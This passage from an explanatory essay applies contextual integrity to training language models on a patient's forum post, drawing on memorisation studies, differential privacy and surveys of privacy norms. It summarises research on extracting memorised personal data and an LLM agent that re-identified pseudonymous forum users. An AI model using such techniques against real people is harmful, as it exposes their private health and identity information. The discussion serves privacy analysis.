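Members would plausibly accept that a reader may act on their advice or repeat it to another patient, but not that someone may collect their stories for an unrelated purpose. Under those norms, training looks like a prima facie violation. A sceptic could answer that nobody in 2016 had a norm about training, so no norm covers this flow of information. Either way, the next step is a moral evaluation, but on the sceptic's view no entrenched norm has a presumption in its favour. Nissenbaum would still put the burden of proof on the company processing the data, which would have to show that the results do no harm and meet people's expectations.

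### Weighing the training flow

The moral evaluation begins with the interests at stake. The developer gains text about daily life with Crohn's disease that medical textbooks rarely contain. Future patients can ask a chatbot a question like Rosa's at any hour and get a useful answer. Rosa gains no more than anybody else, but she bears a small risk that someone will connect the post with her and that her manager will learn about her illness. The forum may lose visitors.

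Wider values give reasons both for and against this use. It seems unfair that a company profits from advice people gave one another for free, and Rosa cannot remove her post from the model. But many people cannot afford to see a specialist, and a model that spreads patients' knowledge more widely makes access to health information more equal.

The last layer is the forum's purpose, which is for patients to help each other. Training could serve this purpose by bringing their advice to people who would never have found the forum. It could also damage the forum, because members who learn about the training may write less frankly or move to closed groups, and patients who get answers from a chatbot may never visit the forum to tell others what worked. An analyst would want evidence for these predictions, such as data on whether members of similar forums post less after a developer collects their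 messages.

On these facts, the training flow probably fails. The benefit to future patients is real, but the developer could have obtained much of it while breaking fewer of the forum's norms. It could have asked the members, agreed terms with them or removed identifying details, but it did none of these. The verdict is much less certain than it would be if somebody had sent the post to Rosa's manager, which would serve none of the forum's purposes.

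### Changing one detail at a time

Suppose the recipient is a university hospital that trains a model only for research on bowel disease. This use is close to the purpose for which Rosa shared the information, and members who dislike commercial training might be glad to help. The use is then more likely to be acceptable under contextual integrity, provided that the hospital follows the norms of medical research, such as ethical review, and uses the model only for that research.

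That proviso may be hard to keep. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a case study of a model that combines data from several sensors to help diagnose sleep problems. The case study's researchers worried that others could later adapt such models to purposes the patients had not foreseen, and that insurers could use the models' outputs to assess risk. If an insurer used the hospital's model to set Rosa's premiums, the original research purpose would no longer justify the flow.

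Now suppose the developer removes usernames, places and dates from the data before training the original general-purpose model. This only partly reduces the risk to Rosa. Brown and colleagues point out that software can reliably find only well-formatted details such as phone numbers, whereas private information in ordinary prose has no clear boundary. A reply that begins "Sorry to hear about the job, I was in the same hospital" reveals something about Rosa without naming her.

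Language models have also made it easier to identify people from the text that remains after names are removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that re-identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles and posts with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. An attacker needs the text to do this, so the danger is greatest if the developer publishes or leaks its cleaned copy of the forum. Removing names therefore reduces the risk to Rosa's interests, which is one layer of the evaluation. It doesn't affect whether the developer treated the members fairly or whether the forum will survive, so the verdict hardly changes.

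Finally, suppose the developer releases the model only inside a chatbot that it sells by subscription. Payment is not suspect in itself, since doctors charge for their work and the forum may carry advertisements. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people in distress by text message, did cause an outcry when it shared data with a for-profit spin-off that was developing customer service software. But that case combined a profit motive with an unrelated purpose, so the outcry does not show which of the two people minded. A chatbot that answers questions about Crohn's disease has a purpose much closer to the forum's. Selling it makes the unfairness to members somewhat worse, but it would not make an acceptable flow unacceptable, as using the model to pick out sick people for advertisers would.

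### Does training move information at all?

A developer might reject this analysis by arguing that training is not an information flow. On this view, a model learns grammar, some facts about Crohn's disease and how people ask for advice, but nothing about Rosa. She would have no more reason to complain than a patient whose case taught a medical student something general about the disease.

This argument leaves out data collection. Before training starts, the forum sends a copy of Rosa's post to the developer's computers, where employees can read it and thieves can steal it. That transfer is an information flow even if the finished model retains nothing. What the model retains determines whether there is also a second flow, from the developer to the model's users.

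There is good evidence that models cannot retain most of what they train on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on datasets of different sizes. They estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits for each parameter, an internal number that training adjusts. By that estimate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, while training sets already ran to hundreds of gigabytes in 2022. The models memorised until their capacity was full, then began to generalise and memorised less about particular examples.

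But we cannot tell from a limit on the total which texts a model memorises. A forum post takes up about a kilobyte, so 450 megabytes could in principle hold hundreds of thousands of them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy harms from AI systems, notes that researchers increasingly regard memorisation as a built-in property of large models rather than an accident of training. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested six models of different sizes and found that the larger ones tended to repeat more personal information word for word.

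Personal details are much easier to recover from a model when they appear many times in its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports tests with email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose messages became public and entered a well-known training set. The researchers recovered only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the data, or about 1 in 600. They recovered 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times, or about 1 in 4. These are minimum figures, and they cover only one archive because few public collections both contain real personal details and are known to have been used in training.

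A model can reproduce text that appears only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined what a model called Comma produced without a prompt, and found 1,767 outputs containing a passage of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that matched the training data. In 18% of these outputs, the first 50 tokens of the passage appeared only once in that data. Because the 18% is a share of the outputs that contained copying, it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see copied text.

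This makes the model unlikely to repeat Rosa's post if it appeared only once. The risk rises if the forum's software quoted her message in every reply or if other websites copied the thread. A developer also can't rule out the risk just by asking the model about her and getting no answer. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies how further training affects memorised information, cites evidence that information can remain recoverable after a model has largely stopped producing it. It also points out that models memorise facts linking people to attributes, as well as exact wording. A model could therefore associate Rosa's username with Crohn's disease without being able to reproduce her post.

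### Inferences and raw signals

A model that memorised nothing could still reveal private facts by inferring them. Nissenbaum's 2019 article compares this to a food chain because companies use simple data to produce more revealing data. The American retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases, and researchers showed that someone's Facebook friends could indicate that person's sexual orientation. Companies tend to assume that if they obtained the simple data properly, they may use whatever they infer from it as they like.

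Nissenbaum argues that a company's ability to draw an inference does not settle whether the resulting flow of information is appropriate. Even if a shop may know that a customer bought vitamins, the norms for that information don't necessarily govern the knowledge that she is pregnant. One could just as well argue that the shop should handle its records of vitamin purchases more carefully because they can reveal a pregnancy. Restrictions on social security numbers in the United States tightened in a similar way once people saw how fraudsters used them.

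This weakens the defence that models learn only general patterns, because those patterns make such inferences possible. Suppose a model learns from thousands of forum posts that a certain mixture of complaints often indicates Crohn's disease. It may then infer from someone's emails about tiredness and cancelled dinners that they have the disease, even if they never posted on the forum and the model has not memorised anything about Rosa or anybody else who did. Whether the inference is appropriate depends on who receives it. A doctor may be able to use it to help the person, but a prospective employer should not have it.

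Contextual integrity is harder to apply to raw signals, such as a mouse click, a GPS coordinate or a motion sensor reading, which Nissenbaum calls data primitives. Most people would have a norm about a search for syphilis, but nobody has one about the electrical pulses in a computer, which become a search only when software interprets them. Researchers have used readings from a phone's movement sensors, along with how fast the owner responds to messages, to predict whether the owner has an impulsive personality. When collected, such readings have too little social meaning for any informational norm to apply.

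Nissenbaum concedes that the theory offers no complete answer, but argues that rival approaches, including consent, are no better. The article proposes, in fairly general terms, that companies should let others inspect the inferences they draw, particularly when the norms for the inferred fact differ from those for the original data, and that they should be accountable for the results.

Anyone who reads English can understand Rosa's post, but training turns it into tiny changes to billions of parameters. Like a raw signal, none of these has any social meaning by itself. An analyst cannot sensibly ask whether the new value of one parameter respects the norms of a patients' forum, but can ask what the developer collected, what the model reveals or infers, and who receives it. So the best way to judge training is probably by the information flows into and out of it.

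### What a developer would have to record

An analyst can assess one post in an afternoon, but a developer trains on billions of documents. To assess those, the developer would need to record much more about its sources than a web address and text.

| What to record | In Rosa's case |
|---|---|
| The social setting | A support forum for patients |
| Who wrote the text, and about whom | Patients, mostly about themselves and sometimes about relatives |
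| The terms on which readers received it | Mutual help, the forum's rules and any refusal of AI training |
| When it appeared and when the developer copied it | 2016 and 2023 |
| What has happened to it since | Whether Rosa has edited or deleted the post |
| Which models used it, and for what | The general-purpose model and every product built on it |

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that leaving out any of the five parameters makes the analysis inconclusive. Nissenbaum's article allows some simplification, which makes the analysis more feasible for a collection of this size. In health care, for example, one can usually assume that the data subject is the patient. A developer could similarly write one rule for all patients' forums, another for newspapers and another for programming sites, and review individually only the sources that fit none of them. Someone would still have to find out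 what the members of patients' forums accept, preferably by asking them.

A rule for each type of source would work best for websites devoted to one subject. A large social network mixes medical questions with jokes, job advertisements and family quarrels, sometimes in a single thread. Brown and colleagues add that in web-scraped text, it is typically impossible to match each piece of private information to the people it belongs to. Rules based on source type would therefore miss many posts about third parties.

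Developers also have to notice when information changes context, which people planning a project may easily miss. One study in Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's report looked at 52 research proposals that had gone through an ethics review at Stanford University. Only 19 explicitly discussed privacy. The study identified 23 distinct information flows in the proposals, 17 of which carried information from one context into another. The projects were academic, not commercial, and the applicants knew that reviewers would ask about risks.

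### What differential privacy settles

Some developers may hope to avoid this record-keeping with a technical guarantee. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Imagine that a developer could train a model on two collections, D and D′, which are identical except that only one includes Rosa's post. The training procedure, A, involves random noise, so it could produce many different models from the same data. For every possible set of resulting models, S, differential privacy requires that

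Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

and that the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, including the post may change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor. The developer sets the limit by choosing ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and somebody studying the model can learn almost nothing from the presence of Rosa's post. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148, which is a weak promise.

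The guarantee is valuable because it holds whatever the post contains and however clever the attacker is. Brown and colleagues explain that it is weaker for ordinary language because one person's secret can appear in several records. If a record is one post, the guarantee for Rosa's post doesn't cover the replies that discuss her illness. If a record is everything one person wrote, the replies are still in other people's records. Protection for a group of records also weakens as the group grows, because the limit for k records is k times ε. If ε is 0.1 and thirty members mention Rosa's illness, the limit for all thirty is 3, and the factor rises from about 1.1 to about 20.

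Even a perfect privacy guarantee would not settle whether a use of data is appropriate. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, treat the two ideas as complementary, with differential privacy describing a property of a data flow and contextual integrity providing a standard for judging whether the flow is appropriate. They suggest that the social context could guide the choice of ε. A developer might set a much lower ε for a patients' forum than for restaurant reviews. *PIMENTO* (2026) attempts to put this combination into practice in a system for searching collections of text. Someone must first supply the norms in ordinary language. The system then converts them into database rules about what data a query can access, and adds noise to the answers.

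Differential privacy addresses one worry about Rosa's post, that the model will reveal it to users. It does not show that the developer was entitled to copy the forum. It also does not prevent the model from inferring a stranger's illness from patterns across many posts, because it is designed to let models learn such patterns. The guarantee would be the same whether the developer wanted to help patients or help insurers avoid them.

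### Adding purpose and dignity

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, address that omission by making purpose a sixth parameter, much as Datta had proposed doing with use. In their example, an AI assistant summarises meetings and drafts emails for a company's employees, and the company later uses the same stored data to estimate how skilled or productive each employee is. The original five parameters may all look the same, but an analyst who has to state the purpose will notice that the company has begun to assess its staff.

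They also add a minimum standard of dignity, which they take from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach. Nussbaum lists ten things that people must be able to do or have to live with dignity, including bodily health, relationships of mutual respect and control over one's environment, which covers seeking work on equal terms. An information flow must suit its context, and it is impermissible if it pushes anyone below the minimum for any of the ten, even if local custom accepts it.

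In a talk about contextual integrity, Roemmich and colleagues applied the framework to Foodinho, a delivery company. Using a customer's rating of a delivery to evaluate the service is appropriate in a marketplace. When the company uses the same rating to evaluate the worker, it is unclear whether the flow is appropriate, and the analyst has to examine the risks to the worker's dignity. Roemmich and colleagues proposed telling workers about the practice, obtaining their consent and letting them see and contest their ratings.

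The dignity standard would settle some versions of Rosa's case. If employers used the model to identify and reject applicants with Crohn's disease, they would deny those people the chance to seek work on equal terms. That would be wrong even in a society where employers routinely asked about illness. The standard is less useful for the original example, because copying one post without asking is unlikely to push Rosa below any of the minimums.

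The purpose parameter applies more directly, but it is difficult to fill in for a general-purpose model. A purpose such as "answering questions" could include comforting a patient or screening job applicants. Roemmich and colleagues suggest linking the analysis to a company's existing data catalogues and access controls, so that any new purpose triggers a new evaluation. This would work well for stored data, which a company can withhold from a use that fails the evaluation. It would work less well after training, because the developer can no longer remove the forum's posts from one use of the model while keeping them in another. A developer that wanted to respect the forum's norms would have to decide before training which uses of the model to refuse.

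## What do people say is appropriate?

A developer can ask the members of a patients' forum or the users of a chatbot which uses of their data they accept, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, whose average agreement that privacy is important was 88.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer can't tell from that number whether users would accept a model being trained on their conversations from last month.

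A narrower question can still be too vague. Suppose a survey asks whether people would mind a company using information about their health. One respondent imagines the firm that runs a hospital's computers, while another imagines an advertiser. Their answers may differ even though they would agree with each other about each company.

### Factorial vignettes

Researchers can remove much of this vagueness with a factorial vignette survey. Each vignette is a short description of one use of data. Every vignette specifies the same kinds of details, such as the recipient and the purpose, and the researchers vary those details. Respondents rate one vignette at a time, with no need to guess who receives the data or why.

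In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) used the method to test two older ways of measuring attitudes to privacy. One asks people how sensitive they consider different types of information. The other, devised by the privacy scholar Alan Westin, sorts people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". In the new survey, 569 respondents rated how well vignettes met their privacy expectations. The vignettes differed in who received the information and how the recipient used it.

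Ratings of sensitive information depended heavily on the recipient and the use, and much less on respondents' Westin categories. Even "unconcerned" respondents said the vignettes did not, on average, meet their expectations, and all three groups had similar ideas about what counts as a violation. This weakens one argument for individual consent, that people differ too much for any shared rule to suit them. Martin and Nissenbaum think a focus on differences between consumers has hidden how far they agree about inappropriate uses.

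The rating question is ambiguous, because a practice can fail to meet someone's "privacy expectations" either by surprising them or by seeming wrong to them. In several later surveys, respondents judged whether a use was appropriate, which comes closer to measuring what they think should happen.

To find out how much each detail matters, researchers usually fit a regression, a formula that predicts ratings from the details of the vignette:

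rating = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u + e

The baseline, β₀, is the predicted rating of a vignette that contains only reference details, such as a hospital as the recipient. Each x stands for one alternative detail, such as an insurer, and equals 1 if the vignette contains it and 0 if not. The β in front of it is the number of points that detail adds or subtracts. The term u is the respondent's tendency to give high or low ratings, and e is the part of the rating that the formula doesn't explain. If the baseline is 40, an insurer lowers the rating by 5 points and a respondent usually rates things 8 points above average, the predicted rating is 40 − 5 + 8 = 43.

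The term for the respondent matters because each person rates many vignettes, and without it the analysis would treat thirty low ratings from one severe judge as thirty independent pieces of evidence. Varying the vignettes at random separates factors that may occur together in real life. For example, insurers might also be the companies that tell people least, and then nobody could say which of the two facts people disliked. In a vignette survey, insurers appear with and without notice equally often, so researchers can measure the two effects separately. *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?* (Vitak, Liao and colleagues, 2023) explains that the changes between vignettes are also subtle, which makes respondents less likely to give answers simply because they look good.

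### Sharing ChatGPT conversations

Tran and colleagues showed each of their 300 respondents 30 vignettes in which someone had received the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. The vignettes varied randomly on seven factors.

| Factor | Possible details |
|---|---|
| Recipient | A big technology company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurer, a university computer scientist, a university social scientist or a charitable foundation |
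| Recipient's location | The United States, the European Union or China |
| Purpose | Eight purposes, including training future AI models, personalising advertising, assessing mental health and fighting terrorism |
| Content | All conversations, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions |
| Notice | The user was asked for consent in advance, informed, or not informed |
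| Anonymity | Anonymised or not |
| Identifying details | Removed or left in |

These details can combine in 10,080 ways. For each vignette, respondents rated how much they agreed that the use was appropriate and that it would concern them, with 50 as neutral. The survey produced 9,000 ratings on each question.

The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, and only the last three factors had detectable effects. In the baseline vignette, a hospital in the United States receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. Every safeguard is in place: the user is asked for consent, the conversations are anonymised, and identifying details are removed. In the table, the safeguards are removed one at a time.

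| Safeguards | Change | Predicted appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| All three | | 41.38 |
| The user receives no notice | −4.15 | 37.23 |
| The conversations are also not anonymised | −1.36 | 35.87 |
| Identifying details also stay in | −2.03 | 33.84 |

Removing all three safeguards lowers the appropriateness score by about 7.5 points. Even with every safeguard, the vignette scores well below 50, and it still would with the highest-scoring recipient, purpose, content and location. Concern rises from 62.36 with every safeguard to 68.23 with none, although the effect of anonymity on concern narrowly misses statistical significance.

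Telling users about the data collection made almost as much difference to ratings as asking for their consent. Vignettes in which users were only told scored 0.37 points lower than those in which they were asked, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This does not establish that people do not care about consent, because the vignettes did not say what the user answered or whether a refusal would have counted. A respondent who imagined saying no would have little reason to rate the use as appropriate.

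The published table contains some misprints. For the comparison between being informed and being asked, it lists a test statistic of −5.42, which would normally indicate a large effect, but dividing the estimate by its standard error gives −0.52. The estimates for location and appropriateness are identical to those for two of the recipients, so the accompanying text, which reports no significant difference, is better evidence on location. These misprints don't affect the subtraction above.

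### Do recipient and purpose matter?

The survey detected no effect of recipient or purpose, which fits poorly with contextual integrity, under which both should matter. Tran and colleagues had expected more concern about insurers and big technology companies, but an insurer scored 0.32 points higher than a hospital for appropriateness. Compared with improving people's experience with AI, training future AI models scored 0.38 points lower and personalised advertising scored 0.71 points lower. A small sample is not a good explanation, because the standard errors were a little over one point and the survey would very probably have detected an average difference of four points.

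Tran and colleagues raise the possibility that people object to the sharing of chatbot data no matter who receives it. In every vignette, the conversations had already gone to a third party. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash may see a hospital she has never visited and an insurer she has never dealt with as equally uninvited. Contextual integrity can explain why both would score badly, but it would not have predicted equal scores.

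Other answers in the same survey support this explanation. Respondents were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers, averaging 62.9 out of 100. They were roughly neutral about its use to improve search results, at 47.7. Willingness fell to 32.6 for moderating content on their social media and to 26.6 for making their own posts more popular. Willingness to have the same conversations used therefore dropped by 36 points between the chatbot and the social network, nearly five times the combined effect of the three safeguards. The comparison is rough, because these questions measured willingness rather than appropriateness and offered different benefits, and the researchers added them after registering their plan for the study. Still, people seem to consider how close a use is to the original conversation.

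The regression could also miss effects that contextual integrity predicts. It estimates whether hospitals score higher or lower on average, across all purposes. The theory is about combinations. Suppose people gave these ratings, which are invented:

| | Assessing mental health | Improving people's experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | 50 | 30 |
| A technology company | 30 | 50 |

Here people care a great deal about which recipient uses the data for which purpose. But each recipient averages 40 and so does each purpose, so a regression that leaves out their combined effects would show no effect for either. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives.

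Some combinations must also have seemed strange to respondents, such as a charitable foundation fighting terrorism by using conversations about somebody's job. Vitak and colleagues, who studied Dutch and American attitudes, removed unrealistic vignettes, such as a doctor collecting data to improve traffic flow, which cut the total from 6,912 to 5,232. They did this because people faced with odd combinations may stop applying the principles they would use in real cases.

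Some respondents may also not have read the vignettes closely. Half finished Tran and colleagues' whole survey, including 30 vignettes and four other sets of questions, in 17 and a half minutes or less. In a pilot, the researchers made people spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because it made the survey noticeably longer and less popular. Presumably, many people had been spending less than five seconds. The three factors with detectable effects were the last three in the text, and each had its own sentence, whereas the recipient, location and purpose shared the opening sentence. A hurried reader may have noticed "not anonymized" and skimmed the rest.

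Other vignette surveys have found that recipient and purpose matter. In May 2019, Vitak and colleagues surveyed 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people, each of whom rated 32 vignettes about uses of their data to infer something about them, such as their health or political views. Respondents disapproved strongly overall, with an average appropriateness rating of about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both countries. Recipient and purpose both significantly affected concern in each country. People worried more about their company's human resources department receiving the data than their local government, and less about its use to improve traffic flow than to build a national database of citizens. Martin reports that an earlier survey of mobile phone users, in which 1,915 people rated 77,480 vignettes, also supported contextual integrity.

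General disapproval therefore doesn't always hide the effects of recipient and purpose. The surveys' results may differ because they described recipients differently. Vitak and colleagues wrote "your doctor" and "your company's human resources (HR) department", which name people who already have a relationship with the respondent and some power over her life. "A hospital" or "an insurance company" may have no connection to her. Contextual integrity defines recipients by their roles in a context, and a hospital that isn't treating the user barely has a role.

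Another possible explanation is that chatbots are new. People who are new to a technology may not yet have learned what is normal there, so they fall back on their general feelings about privacy. More than half of Tran and colleagues' respondents had started using ChatGPT in 2024, about a year before the survey. If this explanation is right, recipient and purpose should matter more to people as they gain experience with chatbots, and researchers could check this by repeating the survey.

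On balance, the evidence still suggests that recipient and purpose matter to people. But ChatGPT users were not detectably more accepting of sharing when the recipient was a university researcher or a charity, or when the purpose was to study the risks of AI. A developer therefore can't assume that a benign recipient or a worthy purpose will make people accept the sharing of their chatbot conversations.

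### Agreement across countries

The Dutch and American answers also show how much norms can vary between places with the same technology. Americans were more concerned about their data being used to prevent crime than to reduce the spread of disease, while the reverse was true for Dutch respondents. Dutch respondents also worried less about law enforcement receiving their data than about local government receiving it, while Americans made no clear distinction between the two. Vitak and colleagues link this pattern to Americans' lower trust in government. The amount of data affected how concerned Americans were but had no detectable effect on the Dutch.

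The word "appropriate" has no direct Dutch translation, and the nearest word the researchers found, *gerechtvaardigd*, suggests legality more than social norms. They therefore compared the two countries only on how concerned people were. A company that trains one model for the whole world would face the same problem when asking people in different languages what is appropriate.

Averages can also hide disagreement within a country. A mean of 37.6 could come from people who all mildly disapprove or from a mix of people who approve and people who strongly object. In the ChatGPT survey, the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average, was 31.3 points, so some ratings must have been well above 50. Part of that spread comes from differences between vignettes and in how people use the scale, but the safeguards changed ratings by only a quarter of the standard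 deviation.

A survey by Gumusel and Sanfilippo, summarised in Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's symposium report, found much the same. It had 500 participants and used 96 scenarios involving language models. Perceived appropriateness had the strongest influence on how people evaluated privacy, but evaluations varied substantially between individuals as well as contexts. Martin and Nissenbaum's finding that people share a view of violations may hold best for uses that almost everyone dislikes. For contested uses, a developer would need the whole distribution of ratings, not only the average, before saying that people share a norm.

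### Do people accept AI training?

Few surveys ask specifically about AI training, and two that do give very different impressions. The less favourable one comes from noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna. After Meta began training on Europeans' public posts, noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 people in Germany who used Meta's services. *Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women). Another 27% had not heard of the plan.

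Asking whether people want a use measures their preference, not whether they think the use is acceptable or would tolerate it. Few people want to pay taxes or see advertisements, but many accept both. The 7% also doesn't mean that the other 93% objected, since some of them may have had no opinion. The Munich study of bank customers can't show how much wanting AI training differs from accepting it, because almost nobody supported the practice it described.

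Only 40% of Instagram users remembered seeing Meta's notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% recalled Meta telling them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Some people may have read the notice and forgotten it, so these numbers probably understate how many saw it. Even so, they make it hard to treat silence as agreement, because the right to object was of little use to anyone who missed the notice.

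noyb argued that the 27% could not have had reasonable expectations about a plan they had never heard of. That is true of predictive expectations about this particular plan. But a person who has never heard of it can still believe that a social network should use her holiday photographs only to show them to her friends. The group also had a stake in the result, because it had sent Meta a legal warning letter and was considering a class action. European law makes users' reasonable expectations relevant when a company relies on its legitimate interest, and noyb commissioned the survey with that argument in mind.

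A more favourable result comes from Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*. Their 157 American participants each read 12 invitations to imaginary research studies that involved talking to a chatbot. The invitations varied in seven ways:

- the topic, which was medical advice or film recommendations;
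- who ran the chatbot, either OpenAI or the National Science Foundation, which funds research for the American government;
- how well the researchers would anonymise the conversations;
- how long they would keep them;
- whether the conversations would improve the model;
- who could reuse them later;
- whether anyone would notify participants of later uses or seek further consent.

Participants agreed to take part in 61% of the studies. Anonymisation had by far the largest effect on their decisions. They were more willing to join if their data would train the chatbot to tailor its answers to them than if it would not be used for training. They also rated studies that used the data to make the chatbot more accurate as more appropriate than studies with no training.

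The wording of the invitations probably made training seem more acceptable. They mentioned its benefits, more accurate or more personal answers, but not the risk that a model might memorise parts of a conversation. The version without training still let researchers reuse the data for other purposes, but didn't offer participants a better chatbot in return. Training had an advantage mainly when the researchers would keep the data indefinitely and share it with outside researchers and companies. In those cases, participants may have been objecting to open-ended reuse more than favouring training.

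The two surveys also put people in different positions. Participants in Alzughbi and colleagues' study were deciding whether to start a conversation, knew beforehand what would happen to it and could say no. The Meta users had already posted their photographs and comments for other reasons when the company announced a new use for them. Under contextual integrity, we would expect a more favourable answer in the first case, because people chose to share the information on terms that included training. Rosa's position is much closer to the Meta users'. The results therefore don't contradict each other, although the surveys differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

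Alzughbi and colleagues also found that people were less willing to take part in a study when nobody would tell them about later uses of their data. But willingness did not differ significantly between studies that would only inform them, let them opt out or ask them to opt in. This resembles the small gap between notice and consent in the ChatGPT survey. Participants could already choose whether to join, which may have made a second choice seem less important. Choice appeared to matter more when the stakes were higher. If the conversations would remain identifiable and be used to improve the model's accuracy, participants felt more comfortable and trusted the researchers more when they could opt in than when they would only be notified.

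The organisation that ran the chatbot had no effect on average, but it mattered in some combinations with other factors. When the topic was medical advice and the data would not improve the model, participants rated a study with OpenAI's chatbot as less safe and less appropriate than one with the National Science Foundation's. That difference disappeared when the topic was film recommendations or the data would improve the model. The result needs to be replicated, because seven factors form 56 pairs and triples, and a researcher who tests many of them against six ratings will find some significant results by chance.

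### Inferences and predictions

A company can also use chatbot conversations to infer things the user never said. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that Shore Ingber and Andalibi surveyed 598 people about such inferences. The survey's vignettes varied the type of information, the recipient and the "data distance", which is how far an AI's output seems from the person's present life. For example, a prediction that someone will become depressed in ten years is more distant than an inference that they are depressed now. The recipients included advertisers, government agencies, technology firms and medical teams.

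Respondents considered it more appropriate to pass on outputs about the present than outputs about the distant future, especially when these concerned identity or major life events, and they felt more ownership of outputs about the present. Their greater acceptance of sharing these outputs is surprising, because an accurate statement about someone's current illness can do immediate damage. Perhaps people see their present condition as a fact that others may sometimes need to know, and a prediction as more like a guess made without consulting them. The survey presented the outputs as serving the public interest, so it does not show how people would react if an insurer used a prediction to raise their premiums.

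People may judge two flows of health information differently because one describes next week and the other describes old age, even if the sender, recipient, subject and transmission principle are the same. Time period isn't one of the five parameters, but an analyst could record it as part of the information type. A developer who has permission to infer something about a user's current needs doesn't automatically have permission to make forecasts about her life.

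### What people say and what they do

An obvious objection to all these surveys is that people's behavior doesn't match their answers. In the ChatGPT survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave to emails or social media posts. On average, respondents also doubted that the conversations would stay private. But 47% had used ChatGPT for advice about health or wellness, 35% for personal finances, about a quarter for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance.

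Researchers call this gap between stated concern and actual disclosure the privacy paradox. Sceptics conclude that actions are the better evidence, because people can say in a survey that privacy matters without giving anything up, but most won't give up a useful service to protect it. If the sceptics are right, a developer should pay more attention to what users type than to how they rate vignettes.

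Much of the paradox disappears once we ask which information flow each piece of evidence concerns. A woman who tells ChatGPT about her debts to get advice has agreed to share them with the chatbot, but not to let its owner pass them to an insurer or an advertiser. Patients tell doctors intimate things, and nobody concludes that they don't mind gossip. Martin and Nissenbaum argue that people adjust their behavior to the details of each situation, which general survey questions leave out. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, an article on the duties of firms, similarly argues that the paradox depends on a particular conception of privacy. People who disclose something contradict themselves only if disclosing it means giving up any claim over what happens to it next.

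Talking to a chatbot can even protect someone's privacy. In *The privacy paradox II*, Wittes and Kohse (2017) discuss the argument that people may care more about keeping sensitive information from neighbours, friends, parents or teachers than from companies. A teenager who asks a chatbot about contraception gives a company a record of the question, but she doesn't have to ask her mother or the family doctor. She may value privacy highly and consider her mother a greater risk than the company.

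Lack of knowledge also explains some of the behaviour. When Alzughbi and colleagues asked participants what happens to the data they give a language model, only 48% answered that it trains future models, and 22% said they did not know. If people don't know their data is used in a certain way, continuing to type doesn't signal that they approve of it.

Other people know how their data is used and have given up on privacy. In both the United States and the Netherlands, Vitak and colleagues found that people who believed online privacy was a lost cause were less concerned about the data uses in the vignettes. Shore Ingber and Andalibi were surprised to find that people who felt more resigned about their data judged the flow of AI outputs to be less appropriate. The studies used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the two results are consistent if resigned people stop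 worrying about data uses that they still think are wrong. In that case, a developer who saw concern fall could easily mistake resignation for acceptance.

In a study that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe, Chanenson and Chetty interviewed 19 American high school students. The students were mostly comfortable with schools collecting data about their academic work, but about half felt uneasy about software that monitored their devices and behaviour. Because students often had to use these systems whatever they thought of them, Chanenson and Chetty suggest that some of the apparent acceptance may be mere compliance.

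The sceptics still have a point, because some people probably do overstate how much they care, and they lose nothing by disapproving of an unnamed hospital in a vignette. But people's actions can't settle what they think is appropriate either, because they decide what to do for many reasons besides whether it is right. In Alzughbi and colleagues' analysis, participants' ratings of appropriateness did not help to predict whether they would join a study once the researchers had taken account of comfort, safety, usefulness and trust. Participants rated the use of a language model in the study, not the treatment of the data specifically, but the result suggests that willingness to take part is a poor substitute for a judgement about what is appropriate.

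The most informative behaviour would be a real choice about the use in question, made by people who understood it and could accept or refuse with equal ease. A developer could offer chatbot users such a choice about training and publish how many agreed. It could also randomly vary the purpose or retention period between users, as in the vignette method but with real consequences. To offer the choice to people like Rosa, who have no account with it, the developer would have to go through the forum. None of the surveys above asked forum members about their old posts, or asked people how they felt about having been described to a chatbot by someone else.

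## How does the law decide what people can reasonably expect?

Courts and regulators often have to decide what people could reasonably expect a company to do with their data. They can rarely survey the public, so they rely on lists of factors, such as whether the person is a customer and whether the data was public. Many of these factors resemble the five parameters of contextual integrity, but judges who apply the same factors can reach quite different conclusions.

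### Respect for context

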